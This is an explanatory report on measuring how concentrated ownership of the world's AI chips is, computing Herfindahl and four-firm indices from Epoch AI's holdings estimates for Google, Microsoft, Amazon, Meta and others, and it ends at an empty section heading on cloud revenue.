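# Computing concentration indices from estimated shares of the global AI compute stock

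## What do the Herfindahl index and the four-firm share measure?

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running AI models. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design the leading ones. The AI compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in existence at a given date. Nobody counts it directly, so analysts usually approximate it by adding up chip sales since 2022. A common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak rate of 8-bit operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes open estimates of who owns the chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total stock of about 20 million.

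Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers, which here means the five largest US data-centre companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025. All of them except Meta rent out some of their computing power to other companies. Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips; CoreWeave is the largest. The remaining holders are Chinese technology companies, the AI developer xAI, ordinary businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the stock because they rent nearly all the computing power they use.

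People want a single number for concentration largely because they worry about power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe growing concern that AI could put unprecedented power in the hands of very few people. AI developers need chips, so a rising concentration of chips would be one warning sign that an outsider can calculate. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a more ambitious, compound measure of how much power each group of actors has over AI.

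### Definitions and a toy case

Both indices start from shares. If holder i has xᵢ units of computing power and the whole stock is X, the holder's percentage share is

sᵢ = 100 × xᵢ / X

With the n holders in order from largest to smallest, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the four-firm share (CR4) and the effective number of holders are

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

CR4 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

effective number = 10,000 / HHI

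The HHI runs from near 0, when there are many tiny holders, to 10,000, when one holder has everything (100² = 10,000). Economists often write shares as fractions, so the HHI runs from near 0 to 1 and the effective number of holders is 1/HHI.

If five holders have shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850, and the four-firm share is 95%. The effective number of holders is 10,000 / 2,850, or about 3.5, meaning that about 3.5 equal holders would give the same HHI.

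### What squaring does

Because the index squares each share, a holder's weight in it grows faster than the holder's size. In the toy case, the largest holder has 40% of the chips but contributes 1,600 of the 2,850 points, or 56%. The smallest has 5% of the chips and contributes less than 1% of the points.

The HHI divided by 100 is the percentage probability that two units of computing power, each picked at random from the whole stock, belong to the same holder. Here that probability is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 28.5%. Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, note that ecologists use the same calculation, called Simpson's index, for the probability that two organisms from a habitat belong to the same species.

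They also give a way to split the index in two. In percentage terms,

HHI = 10,000 / n + the sum of (sᵢ − 100/n)²

The first part depends only on the number of holders, and the second only on how far their shares lie from the average. Five equal holders would score 2,000. The toy shares differ from the 20% average by 20, 10, −5, −10 and −15 points, and the squares of those gaps add up to 850. So 2,000 of the 2,850 points come from having only five holders, and 850 come from their unequal shares. A pure measure of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, would reflect only the inequality, so it gives two equal holders the same score as a thousand equal holders.

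Unlike the HHI, CR4 is a plain sum of shares, so any transfer of chips among the top four leaves it unchanged. Suppose the largest holder in the toy case buys chips amounting to 10% of the stock from the second largest. The shares become 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5%. CR4 is still 95%, while the HHI rises to 3,250. CR4 also doesn't depend on how many holders share the remaining 5%.

*The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, gives a starker pair of industries. In one, a single company has 50% of the market, three have 10% each and twenty have 1% each. In the other, four companies have 20% each, and we can assume that twenty companies with 1% each again hold the rest. CR4 is 80% in both.

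| Shares (%) | CR4 | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 95% | 2,850 | 3.5 |
| 50, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 95% | 3,250 | 3.1 |
| 50, 10, 10, 10, and twenty holders of 1 | 80% | 2,820 | 3.5 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, and twenty holders of 1 | 80% | 1,620 | 6.2 |

Conversely, the first and third rows have almost the same HHI, though their four-firm shares are 15 points apart. One dominant holder among many small ones can produce the same HHI as a few mid-sized ones, and a reader who sees only the HHI cannot tell the two cases apart. This is a good reason to report both numbers along with the largest holder's share.

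The two indices also react differently to errors in the estimated holdings. Suppose the toy shares come from holdings of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units, and the largest holder turns out to have 50 units instead of 40, or 25% more. The total rises to 110, the HHI rises from 2,850 to 3,099, and CR4 rises by less than half a point. Now suppose instead that the smallest holder has 6.25 units instead of 5, also 25% more. The HHI falls by only 56 points, to 2,794, but CR4 falls by more than a point, because the share held outside the top four has grown. Adajar and colleagues note that the HHI is still reasonably informative when data on very small firms are missing, but that accurate shares for the largest firms are crucial.

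Economists usually justify squaring the shares, rather than cubing them or using some other weighting, with the Cournot model, in which a few firms sell an identical product and each sets its output on the assumption that the others will not change theirs. In that model, the industry's profit over variable costs, as a fraction of its revenue, equals the HHI (on the 0-to-1 scale) divided by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With an HHI of 0.285 and an elasticity of 2, the margin would be about 14%. This justification fits a stock of chips poorly, because the holders do not all sell computing power, let alone the same product at one price. Meta uses its chips for its own services, and Google splits its own between cloud customers and internal work. The probability reading applies equally well to chips because it needs no assumptions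 about prices. It does not rule out other weightings, though, and Adajar and colleagues found little reason in principle to prefer the HHI to its main rivals.

### Where the index comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the index in a 1945 book on national power and foreign trade, to measure how concentrated a country's imports and exports were among its trading partners. He used the square root of the sum of squared shares. Orris Herfindahl used the sum itself in a 1950 doctoral thesis on the US steel industry. Adajar and colleagues describe Herfindahl as unaware of the earlier work, but according to Conversable Economist, his thesis mentions it in a footnote. In 1955 a third economist, Gideon Rosenbluth, credited Herfindahl with inventing the index. He withdrew the credit in 1961, but by then the index was already known by Herfindahl's name. Morris Adelman proposed the effective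 number in 1969, calling it the "numbers equivalent".

Hirschman was interested in how a large state can use its trading partners' dependence as political leverage. That is arguably closer to current worries about AI chips than the pricing questions that made the index famous.

### The 1,800 mark

Both measures are well known because of merger control. The US Justice Department's first merger guidelines, in 1968, used CR4, and the agencies switched to the HHI in the early 1980s (Hovenkamp 2026, *Merger Law*). Under the current guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated (Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*). That threshold corresponds to an effective number of about 5.6 firms, which puts it between the HHI of six equal firms (1,667) and that of five (2,000).

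The threshold was 1,800 from 1982, rose to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) jointly issued the present guidelines. After the change of administration, the FTC chairman announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. In August 2026, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that measures concentration along the AI supply chain, still used 1,800 as the agencies' current threshold.

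For the AI compute stock, an HHI of 1,800 is only a reference point. The agencies apply it to shares of sales in a market of competing products, and only to judge mergers. The legal presumption against a deal also requires that the deal raise the HHI by more than 100 points. A stock of chips is an asset, spread across companies in different lines of business. An HHI of 2,000 for that stock would mean that it is about as concentrated as if five companies held equal shares, but would not show whether anyone had broken a law.

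### Choices that come before the arithmetic

The formulas take a minute to apply. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the inputs. An analyst first has to settle the total, the unit, the holder, what to include, and the date.

The total stock is the X in the share formula. If the true stock is 10% larger than estimated and the extra chips are spread among many tiny holders, every named share falls by a factor of 1.1 and the HHI by a factor of 1.21. The toy index drops from 2,850 to 2,355 and CR4 from 95% to about 86%, although the five named companies' holdings are unchanged.

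Shares could be measured in number of chips, H100e, the electrical power the chips draw, or money. Akimitsu's index for the cloud layer, 1,410, is based on cloud revenue, which the paper labels as a stand-in for installed computing capacity. This measure leaves out Meta, one of the four largest owners of AI chips, because Meta has no cloud business.

The holder of computing power can be its owner or its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes the two, which differ wherever an AI developer rents from a cloud company. One can also group holders by country. In Akimitsu's figures for the developers of frontier AI models, the HHI stays near 500 by company but exceeds 5,000 by country. Treating two holders with shares a and b as one raises the HHI by 2ab, a rule the merger guidelines also use. In the toy case, joining the two smallest holders adds 2 × 10 ×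 5 = 100 points, and joining the two largest adds 2,400.

Inclusion concerns the chips that are not attributed to a named company. Epoch AI groups the official purchases of all mainland Chinese companies into one category, estimates smuggled chips separately, and leaves a significant minority of the stock under "Other". Neither "China" nor "Other" is a single holder, so squaring its share as if it were one would overstate the index. Akimitsu keeps such a remainder in the total but does not square it, which treats it as many tiny holders and gives a lower bound. If the last 5% in the toy case were a remainder of this kind, the HHI would lie between 2,825 and 2,850, a difference that matters little. With a remainder of 30%, the range would be 900 points wide.

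The date of the estimates affects the result. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its vendor books the revenue, usually on delivery to an immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the final owner. The chip may not run in a data centre until weeks or months later. An analyst who takes one company's holdings from a recent announcement and the world total from an earlier sales estimate will overstate that company's share, and squaring the share will magnify the error if the company is the largest holder.

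## How are each company's AI chips estimated?

Most large owners do not publish how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold since 2022 and then divides them among the buyers. Most of the work concerns Nvidia, which sells to many customers. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or about two-thirds of the world total. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easier to assign, because until the end of 2025 each company kept the chips it designed.

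### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing from networking. Epoch AI takes the computing part, splits it among chip models with the help of executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides by price:

chips sold = revenue from a model / average price per chip

For example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's, in the quarter ending in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of a B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, was between $33,000 and $42,000. At $37,000 per chip, $11 billion is the revenue from about 300,000 chips. Each can perform about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the quarter's Blackwell sales added roughly 750,000 H100e.

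Price is the weakest input. Epoch AI collects prices from news reports and analysts. These sources disagree, and they do not always make clear whether a price covers only the chip or also its share of a server. For the H100 and its update, the H200, Epoch AI uses a 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000. The estimated number of chips is 28% higher at the low end of that range than at the high end.

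One good outside check on the Nvidia estimates is a disclosure by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, Huang's figures total 11.5 million H100e and the model's total 10.65 million, so the model may be about 7% too low. An error of this kind would shift the estimates for all of Nvidia's customers in the same direction. Correcting it would matter most for Google, whose share of the world total would fall because most of its chips are not Nvidia's.

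### Dividing Nvidia's chips among the hyperscalers

Nvidia regularly discloses how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. "Cloud service providers" accounted for about 45% in the quarter ending in July 2024, and "large cloud service providers" for about 50% in the quarters ending in January, April and July 2025. "Hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over 50% in the quarter ending in January 2026.

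The change of label matters because Epoch AI takes "cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. On that reading, the five companies accounted for about 60% of revenue in mid-2025 and a little over 50% at the end of the year. Nvidia's finance chief supported this reading by explaining that the year-end figure covered the company's top five customers. Epoch AI also assumes that the percentages include chips that reach the hyperscalers through server makers such as Dell. This is plausible because so much of Nvidia's hardware passes through intermediaries that direct sales to the hyperscalers could hardly reach 50%.

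Epoch AI divides the group total among the companies, starting from two outside estimates. Bloomberg analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's revenue up to January 2025, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia chips each bought in 2024. Epoch AI averages the two and converts the result from a share of Nvidia's total revenue to a share of its data-centre revenue. Data-centre sales made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% becomes 19 / 0.88, or between 21 and 22%.

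| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

The two sources agree that Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta, but they are less independent on how large each company's share is. Omdia's count of all Nvidia chips was well below Epoch AI's, so Epoch AI rescaled Omdia's figures for the five buyers to add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue. The rescaled figures are therefore evidence only for the proportions between the companies.

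Analysts had published no newer estimates for 2025, although Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power that year as in 2024. Epoch AI therefore adjusted the old shares to fit the other information it had. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had 37% in 2024, and Oracle had less than 8%. Nvidia's figure of 50% for the large cloud providers in 2025 meant that the four companies together must have gained at least five points. Epoch AI gave some of these to Oracle and about two each to Amazon and Google. It also describes moving a point from Google to Amazon because Bloomberg's latest figures favoured Amazon, but later says that it treats the two alike, at about 9% each. One point equals roughly 0.13 million H100e.

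Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's sales rises from 11% to 13% in 2025, based on its capital spending (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. At 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capex in 2025 than in 2024, which is hard to believe of a company that was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. At 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of roughly $200 billion, Meta would have spent about $26 billion on Nvidia hardware, a little over a third of its $72 billion capex. Meta also announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy about 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which would have been an eighth of those sold. It never confirmed that it did, and Omdia's estimate of its purchases is a third lower.

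The estimate for Oracle depends even more on capex. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta, so its proportional share of Nvidia's sales would be 6%. Epoch AI raised this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends nearly all its capex on equipment. The 2025 share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of the year. As a rough check, about 250,000 H100e were running by September at its largest project, a campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. For 2024, Epoch AI has only Omdia's figure.

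Capex supports some of the estimates better than others. When Epoch AI tried to estimate Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got about 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta. It regards these results as consistent with the shares it uses, but the three-point gap for Microsoft equals about 0.4 million H100e. Capex is weak evidence of Google's and Amazon's Nvidia purchases, because both companies spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon also builds warehouses. The best evidence that they kept buying from Nvidia is a report in The Information, a technology news site, that each had ordered at least $10 billion worth of Blackwell server racks. A $10 billion order is about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025, though some buyers cancelled or delayed their orders.

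### Correcting for the hyperscalers' discount

A company's share of Nvidia's revenue is slightly smaller than its share of the chips if it pays less per chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do. Let p be the full price, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the market. The average price of a chip is then

h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

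A hyperscaler pays only p(1 − d). Compared with a buyer who pays the average price, it gets more chips per dollar by the factor

p(1 − hd) / p(1 − d) = (1 − hd) / (1 − d)

With h = 0.5, a 5% discount gives 0.975 / 0.95 = 1.026, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.056. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by a factor of 1.03 to 1.06. With h = 0.6, which is closer to the five companies' share for most of 2025, the range would be 1.02 to 1.04. Strictly, h should be the hyperscalers' share of chips, but Nvidia discloses their share of revenue. Using the revenue share instead changes the factor by at most about 0.003.

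For example, about 0.4 million of Nvidia's 13 million H100e went to China through official channels, which leaves 12.6 million. Microsoft's holding is 21% × 1.045 × 12.6 million, or about 2.8 million H100e. The discount correction, the factor of 1.045, accounts for 0.12 million of that.

Epoch AI also assumes that the hyperscalers bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and this assumption could matter just as much. By its price estimates, a dollar spent on B200s in 2025 bought about 1.7 times as many H100e as a dollar spent on H100s. If half of all spending went to B200s but 60% of Microsoft's did, Microsoft would have received about 5% more H100e per dollar than the average customer, as large an effect as a 10% discount. Epoch AI notes that hyperscalers may get new chips early, but that some neoclouds do too.

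### Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips

Google designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the detailed design and arranges the manufacturing. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 financial year, and about 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of this to Google.

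It then estimates the price of a TPU, since there is no public price. It adds up the costs of silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price as gross margin. Under that assumption, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for 1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. For the newest model, the TPU v7, the estimated price is about $12,000. Two outside estimates are close to that, but a third is only $8,000.

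Epoch AI's announcement gives an estimate of almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The width of that interval, 1.4 million H100e, is greater than Oracle's entire holding. The uncertainty is only about the number of chips, because Google owned essentially all TPUs until the end of 2025. Ownership becomes harder to assign in 2026 because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs for itself.

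Amazon announced in February 2026 that it had received over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, its main AI chip at the time. Each is worth about 0.66 H100e, for a total of 0.92 million H100e. This direct count is much better evidence than Epoch AI's first estimate of 2.5 million chips, which it scaled up from two large Amazon sites. Older Amazon chips might add another 0.2 million H100e. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3, which had only just become available.

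AMD's chips go mainly to Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, but the evidence for their shares is thin. Epoch AI's only source is Omdia, which estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about 50% of AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats the Meta and Microsoft shares as high estimates and carries them forward to 2025 with wide margins, for example 30 to 60% for Meta. Because AMD sells far fewer chips than Nvidia, even a large error in these shares has a limited effect on the overall estimates.

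Epoch AI does not count chips that Meta and Microsoft designed for themselves. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands, but most are probably older models, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI believes the designers it leaves out account for a combined total of less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### xAI and CoreWeave

Almost all of xAI's computing power is in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI can therefore estimate xAI's holdings from observations of the sites and company statements about which chips they contain. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is about 550,000 H100e. This figure probably lags behind xAI's purchases, because it is based mainly on capacity that has come online. It also includes all of Colossus 2, although outside investors own part of it.

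CoreWeave is a listed company and discloses a good deal about its fleet. It ended 2023 with 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts (MW) of power capacity, and 2024 with 250,000 chips and 360 MW. In 2024 it therefore added 197,000 chips and 290 MW:

290 MW / 197,000 chips = 1,472 watts per chip

Epoch AI calculates 1,454 watts per chip from the specifications of H100 servers, very close to the figure from CoreWeave's disclosures. The H100 itself draws up to 700 watts, and the rest goes to other parts of the server, networking and similar equipment.

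In 2025 CoreWeave reported quarterly figures only for power. Its capacity reached 850 MW by the end of the year, up 490 MW. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave's new chips followed Nvidia's overall sales mix outside China, and that the delay between purchase and use shrank from three months to about five weeks. A B200 needs an estimated 2,080 watts, including other equipment, and its successor, the B300, needs 2,258 watts. On these assumptions, the extra power supported about 247,000 chips. CoreWeave's whole running fleet came to 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100e.

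Epoch AI checked the estimate of CoreWeave's chips against the company's revenue. At typical rental prices, and with customers using the chips 80% of the time, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

The company probably also owned chips that were still waiting for power. Epoch AI adds those needed for roughly the first five weeks of 2026, which raises the estimate by 71,000 H100e to 852,000. The write-up lists this inventory as 79,000 chips, but the estimated fleet grows by only 23,000, from 497,000 to 520,000. An increase of 71,000 H100e is plausible for 23,000 mostly Blackwell chips but far too small for 79,000. The 852,000 total is still the right one to compare with the hyperscalers' holdings, which also include chips that have been sold but are not yet running.

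### The base table

The worked examples below all start from these rounded holdings at the end of 2025.

| Holder | Million H100e | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | Broadcom's revenue; share of Nvidia's sales | TPU prices |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | Two analyst estimates of its share of Nvidia's sales | No analyst estimate for 2025 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | Amazon's count of Trainium2; share of Nvidia's sales | Nvidia purchases in 2025 |
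| Meta | 2.3 | Analyst estimates; capex | AMD purchases rest on one source |
| Oracle | 1.1 | Capex | One source for 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Disclosed power and chip counts | Mix of chips in 2025 |
| xAI | 0.55 | Observation of two data centres | Lags behind purchases |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 | Nvidia's sales in China; estimates of Huawei's output | Analysts disagree about Huawei |
| Unlisted holders | 3.2 | What remains of the total | Absorbs errors in all other rows |
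| Total | 20.0 | Sales of all tracked chips | Nvidia's prices |

Epoch AI's headline holdings are mostly medians from a simulation that varies the uncertain inputs. Several rows match figures in its published text. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 5 million H100e for Google, 2.3 million for Meta, 550,000 for xAI and 20 million for the world. Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reports Epoch AI's breakdown for Google as about 3.8 million in TPUs and 1.3 million in other processors, which adds up to 5.1 million.

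The figure in the Chinese row can be reconstructed by adding official purchases from Nvidia (0.4 million) to Huawei's chips for 2024 (0.18 million) and 2025 (0.53 million). The sum, 1.11 million, excludes smuggled chips and is consistent with Epoch AI's statement that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total.

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were read off Epoch AI's chart, so they need more care. The five hyperscalers in the base table together hold 14.3 million H100e, or 71.5% of the stock, close to Epoch AI's figure of 71%. A large error in one company's figure would therefore have to be offset by an opposite error in another's.

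A rough reconstruction from the sales shares also comes close. It gives Microsoft 2.8 million H100e and Oracle 1.0 million, before counting either company's AMD chips. Amazon gets 1.2 million from Nvidia chips and 0.9 to 1.1 million from its own, for a total of 2.1 to 2.3 million. The calculation probably runs a little low, since it starts from a rounded-down Nvidia total and gives Google 1.2 million Nvidia H100e, while Morris reports 1.3 million. The largest unexplained gap is Amazon's, where the reconstruction falls at most about 0.4 million short of the 2.5 million reading.

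The unlisted row is 20 million minus the 16.8 million in the rows above. Epoch AI separately estimates that roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to owners it does not list individually, which would be a little over 3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) includes the full table, with more precise holdings, as a download.

### Counting clusters one by one

Another method is to start from the data centres, estimate the size of every large group of AI chips and add them up by owner. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) did this for 2019 to early 2025 in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Their automated web searches found over 20,000 pages and about 2,500 possible systems, which they combined with existing lists and manual searches. The resulting dataset has about 500 AI supercomputers, each on a single campus and with at least 1% of the performance of the world's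 leading system when it started operating.

Even so, they estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Low coverage alone would not distort a concentration index. If a dataset captured exactly 15% of every company's chips, all the shares would be correct. The trouble is uneven coverage. If it captures a fraction cᵢ of the xᵢ units that holder i owns, the holder's apparent share is

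100 × cᵢxᵢ / (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ)

Pilz and colleagues compared their data with public reports of how many chips companies had. Their data covered about 43% of Meta's H100s, 14 to 25% of Microsoft's, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's or Amazon's. If two companies owned equal numbers of chips, but the data covered 43% of one company's chips and 5% of the other's, they would appear to have 90% and 10% of the total. Their HHI would be about 8,200 instead of 5,000.

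Coverage is just as uneven across chips. The dataset includes 20 to 37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia's customers often announce their clusters, while Google mostly uses its TPUs in its own data centres and has little reason to publicise them. Pilz and colleagues therefore analyse countries and the split between the public and private sectors, but not individual companies. An index of concentration among companies based on their dataset would miss most of the chips held by Google, the largest holder.

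More recent counts have the same problem. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, tracks 460,904 Hopper chips in operation, about 12% of the 4 million that Huang said Nvidia had sold outside China. Colossus 1 alone accounts for 200,000 of the tracked chips, so a share computed from the index would give xAI at least 43% of the world's Hoppers. Private fleets are larger and harder to see than national supercomputers, which are easy to find and count exactly.

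Tracking individual data centres is still useful when a company keeps most of its chips at a few large sites, as xAI does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database updated in November 2026, tracks such sites using satellite images and building permits. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data-centre tracking covered a minority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI uses this tracking to estimate xAI's holdings and to check Oracle's, and relies on sales for companies whose chips are spread more widely.

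## What do the indices come to at the end of 2025?

The base table contains all the inputs for the formulas. The holdings are Epoch AI's estimates, but the index values were calculated for this report from rounded figures.

| Holder | Million H100e | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625.0 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17.0 | 289.0 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156.3 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5 | 132.3 |
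| Oracle | 1.1 | 5.5 | 30.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.25 | 18.1 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.75 | 7.6 |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 | 5.5 | not squared |
| Unlisted holders | 3.2 | 16.0 | not squared |
| Total | 20.0 | 100 | 1,258 |

The HHI is about 1,258, well below the 1,800 mark in the merger guidelines. CR4 is 25 + 17 + 12.5 + 11.5 = 66%. The effective number of holders is 10,000 / 1,258, or 7.9. Two units of computing power picked at random have a 12.6% chance of belonging to the same named company.

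Google owns a quarter of the chips but contributes half of the HHI, and the four largest holders together contribute 96% of it. Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI together own 12.5% of the stock, the same share as Amazon, but they add only 56 points to the HHI, compared with Amazon's 156. Errors in the smaller rows therefore have little effect on it. The HHI would rise by 23 points if xAI owned twice as many chips as estimated and the extra ones came out of the unlisted row, and by 131 points if Google owned 10% more.

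Even if the hyperscalers' holdings are correct to the nearest 0.1 million H100e, rounding means the exact HHI could be about 36 points higher or lower, and CR4 a full percentage point. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle could also be wrong because they were read from a chart, but the HHI can be checked without them. According to Epoch AI's published text, Google has about 25% of the stock, Meta has 2.3 million H100e, or 11.5%, and all five hyperscalers together have 71%. That leaves 34.5% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The sum of their squared shares is smallest if each has 11.5%, and largest if Microsoft equals Google's 25% and Amazon has the remaining 9.5%. With CoreWeave and xAI included, the HHI must then lie between 1,180 and 1,498. A misread chart could therefore change the baseline HHI noticeably, but not raise it above 1,800.

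### Why 1,258 is a lower bound

The calculation follows Akimitsu in including the Chinese and unlisted holdings in the total without squaring their shares, as if they belonged to many tiny owners. Squaring each owner's share separately would raise the index by at most 30 points for the Chinese companies and 256 points for the unlisted holders.

Epoch AI's charts include Tesla under "Other", but it is one of the few owners in that group with a known holding. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e of AI training capacity at the end of September 2025. Tesla's share of the stock is 0.6%, so squaring it separately would add 0.36 of a point to the HHI.

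CR4 can be calculated without such an assumption because Epoch AI names Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four largest owners. All Chinese companies combined own less than half as much as Meta. Epoch AI also considers CoreWeave the likely sixth-largest owner of Nvidia computing power, which makes it very unlikely that an unlisted company owns more than Meta. The 66% figure is therefore an estimate of CR4 itself, while 1,258 is an estimate of the lowest possible HHI.

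Both the HHI and CR4 depend on the estimate of the total stock. Epoch AI leaves out some chip designers, which it estimates account for at most 10% of the world's AI computing power. If they accounted for the full 10%, the stock would be 22.2 million H100e. If small owners held all the extra chips, the HHI would fall to 1,019 and CR4 to 59%. The actual effect is probably smaller, because Meta and Microsoft own some of those chips, so including them would raise the two companies' holdings as well as the total.

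### What happens with a smaller total

An analyst who has holdings for only the seven named companies might add them up and divide by the sum, 15.7 million H100e. Nobody's holdings change, but every share grows by a factor of 20 / 15.7 = 1.27, and the HHI grows by the square of that factor. In general, if X is the whole stock and T is the smaller total, then

HHI with total T = HHI with total X × (X / T)²

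For the seven companies, this gives 1,258 × 1.62 = 2,042. CR4 rises to 84%. The same stock of chips now looks "highly concentrated" under the merger guidelines.

| Chips in the total | Million H100e | HHI | CR4 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stock | 20.0 | 1,258 | 66% | 7.9 |
| Named and Chinese companies | 16.8 | 1,783 | 79% | 5.6 |
| Seven named companies | 15.7 | 2,042 | 84% | 4.9 |
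| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 | 2,411 | 92% | 4.1 |

The last row also removes CoreWeave and xAI from the sum of squares. With the seven holdings fixed, the HHI rises above 1,800 when the total falls below about 16.7 million H100e. Leaving out only the unlisted holders lowers the total almost to that level.

For an index of the world's AI chips, the shortcut is wrong because it assumes that everyone outside the seven companies owns nothing. They own 4.3 million H100e, more than Microsoft does. The shortcut also makes the result depend on which companies a dataset names. If Epoch AI gave Tesla its own row, with the 120,000 H100e it reported, the named total would rise to 15.82 million and the shortcut's HHI would fall from 2,042 to 2,012, although no chips had changed owners. With the whole stock as the total, the same addition raises the HHI by a third of a point, which is consistent with a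 lower bound that should rise as more owners are identified.

The 2,042 is correct, but only as a measure of how evenly the seven companies' chips are spread among those seven. The probability that two randomly chosen units of the whole stock both belong to the group is 0.785², or 61.6%. If both do, the chance that they have the same owner is 20.4%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the baseline's 12.6%.

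The total can also be too small because it and the holdings refer to different dates, which is harder to notice. The 20 million H100e are chips sold by the end of 2025, and many of them were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Dividing the base table's holdings by 16 million gives an HHI of 1,966, and dividing them by 12 million gives an impossible CR4 of 110%. The holdings have to be adjusted for the same delay as the total. With a one-quarter delay, Google has around 4 million H100e in operation, which is still 25% of the 16 million.

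Akimitsu's rules for the total would prevent some of these errors. The paper uses the published world or national total instead of adding up the listed participants. If the listed quantities add up to more than the published total, it uses their sum, so no share can exceed 100%. This second rule would prevent the impossible CR4 but not the error in the 16 million case, where the seven holdings do not exceed the total.

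### Cloud revenue as a stand-in for chips

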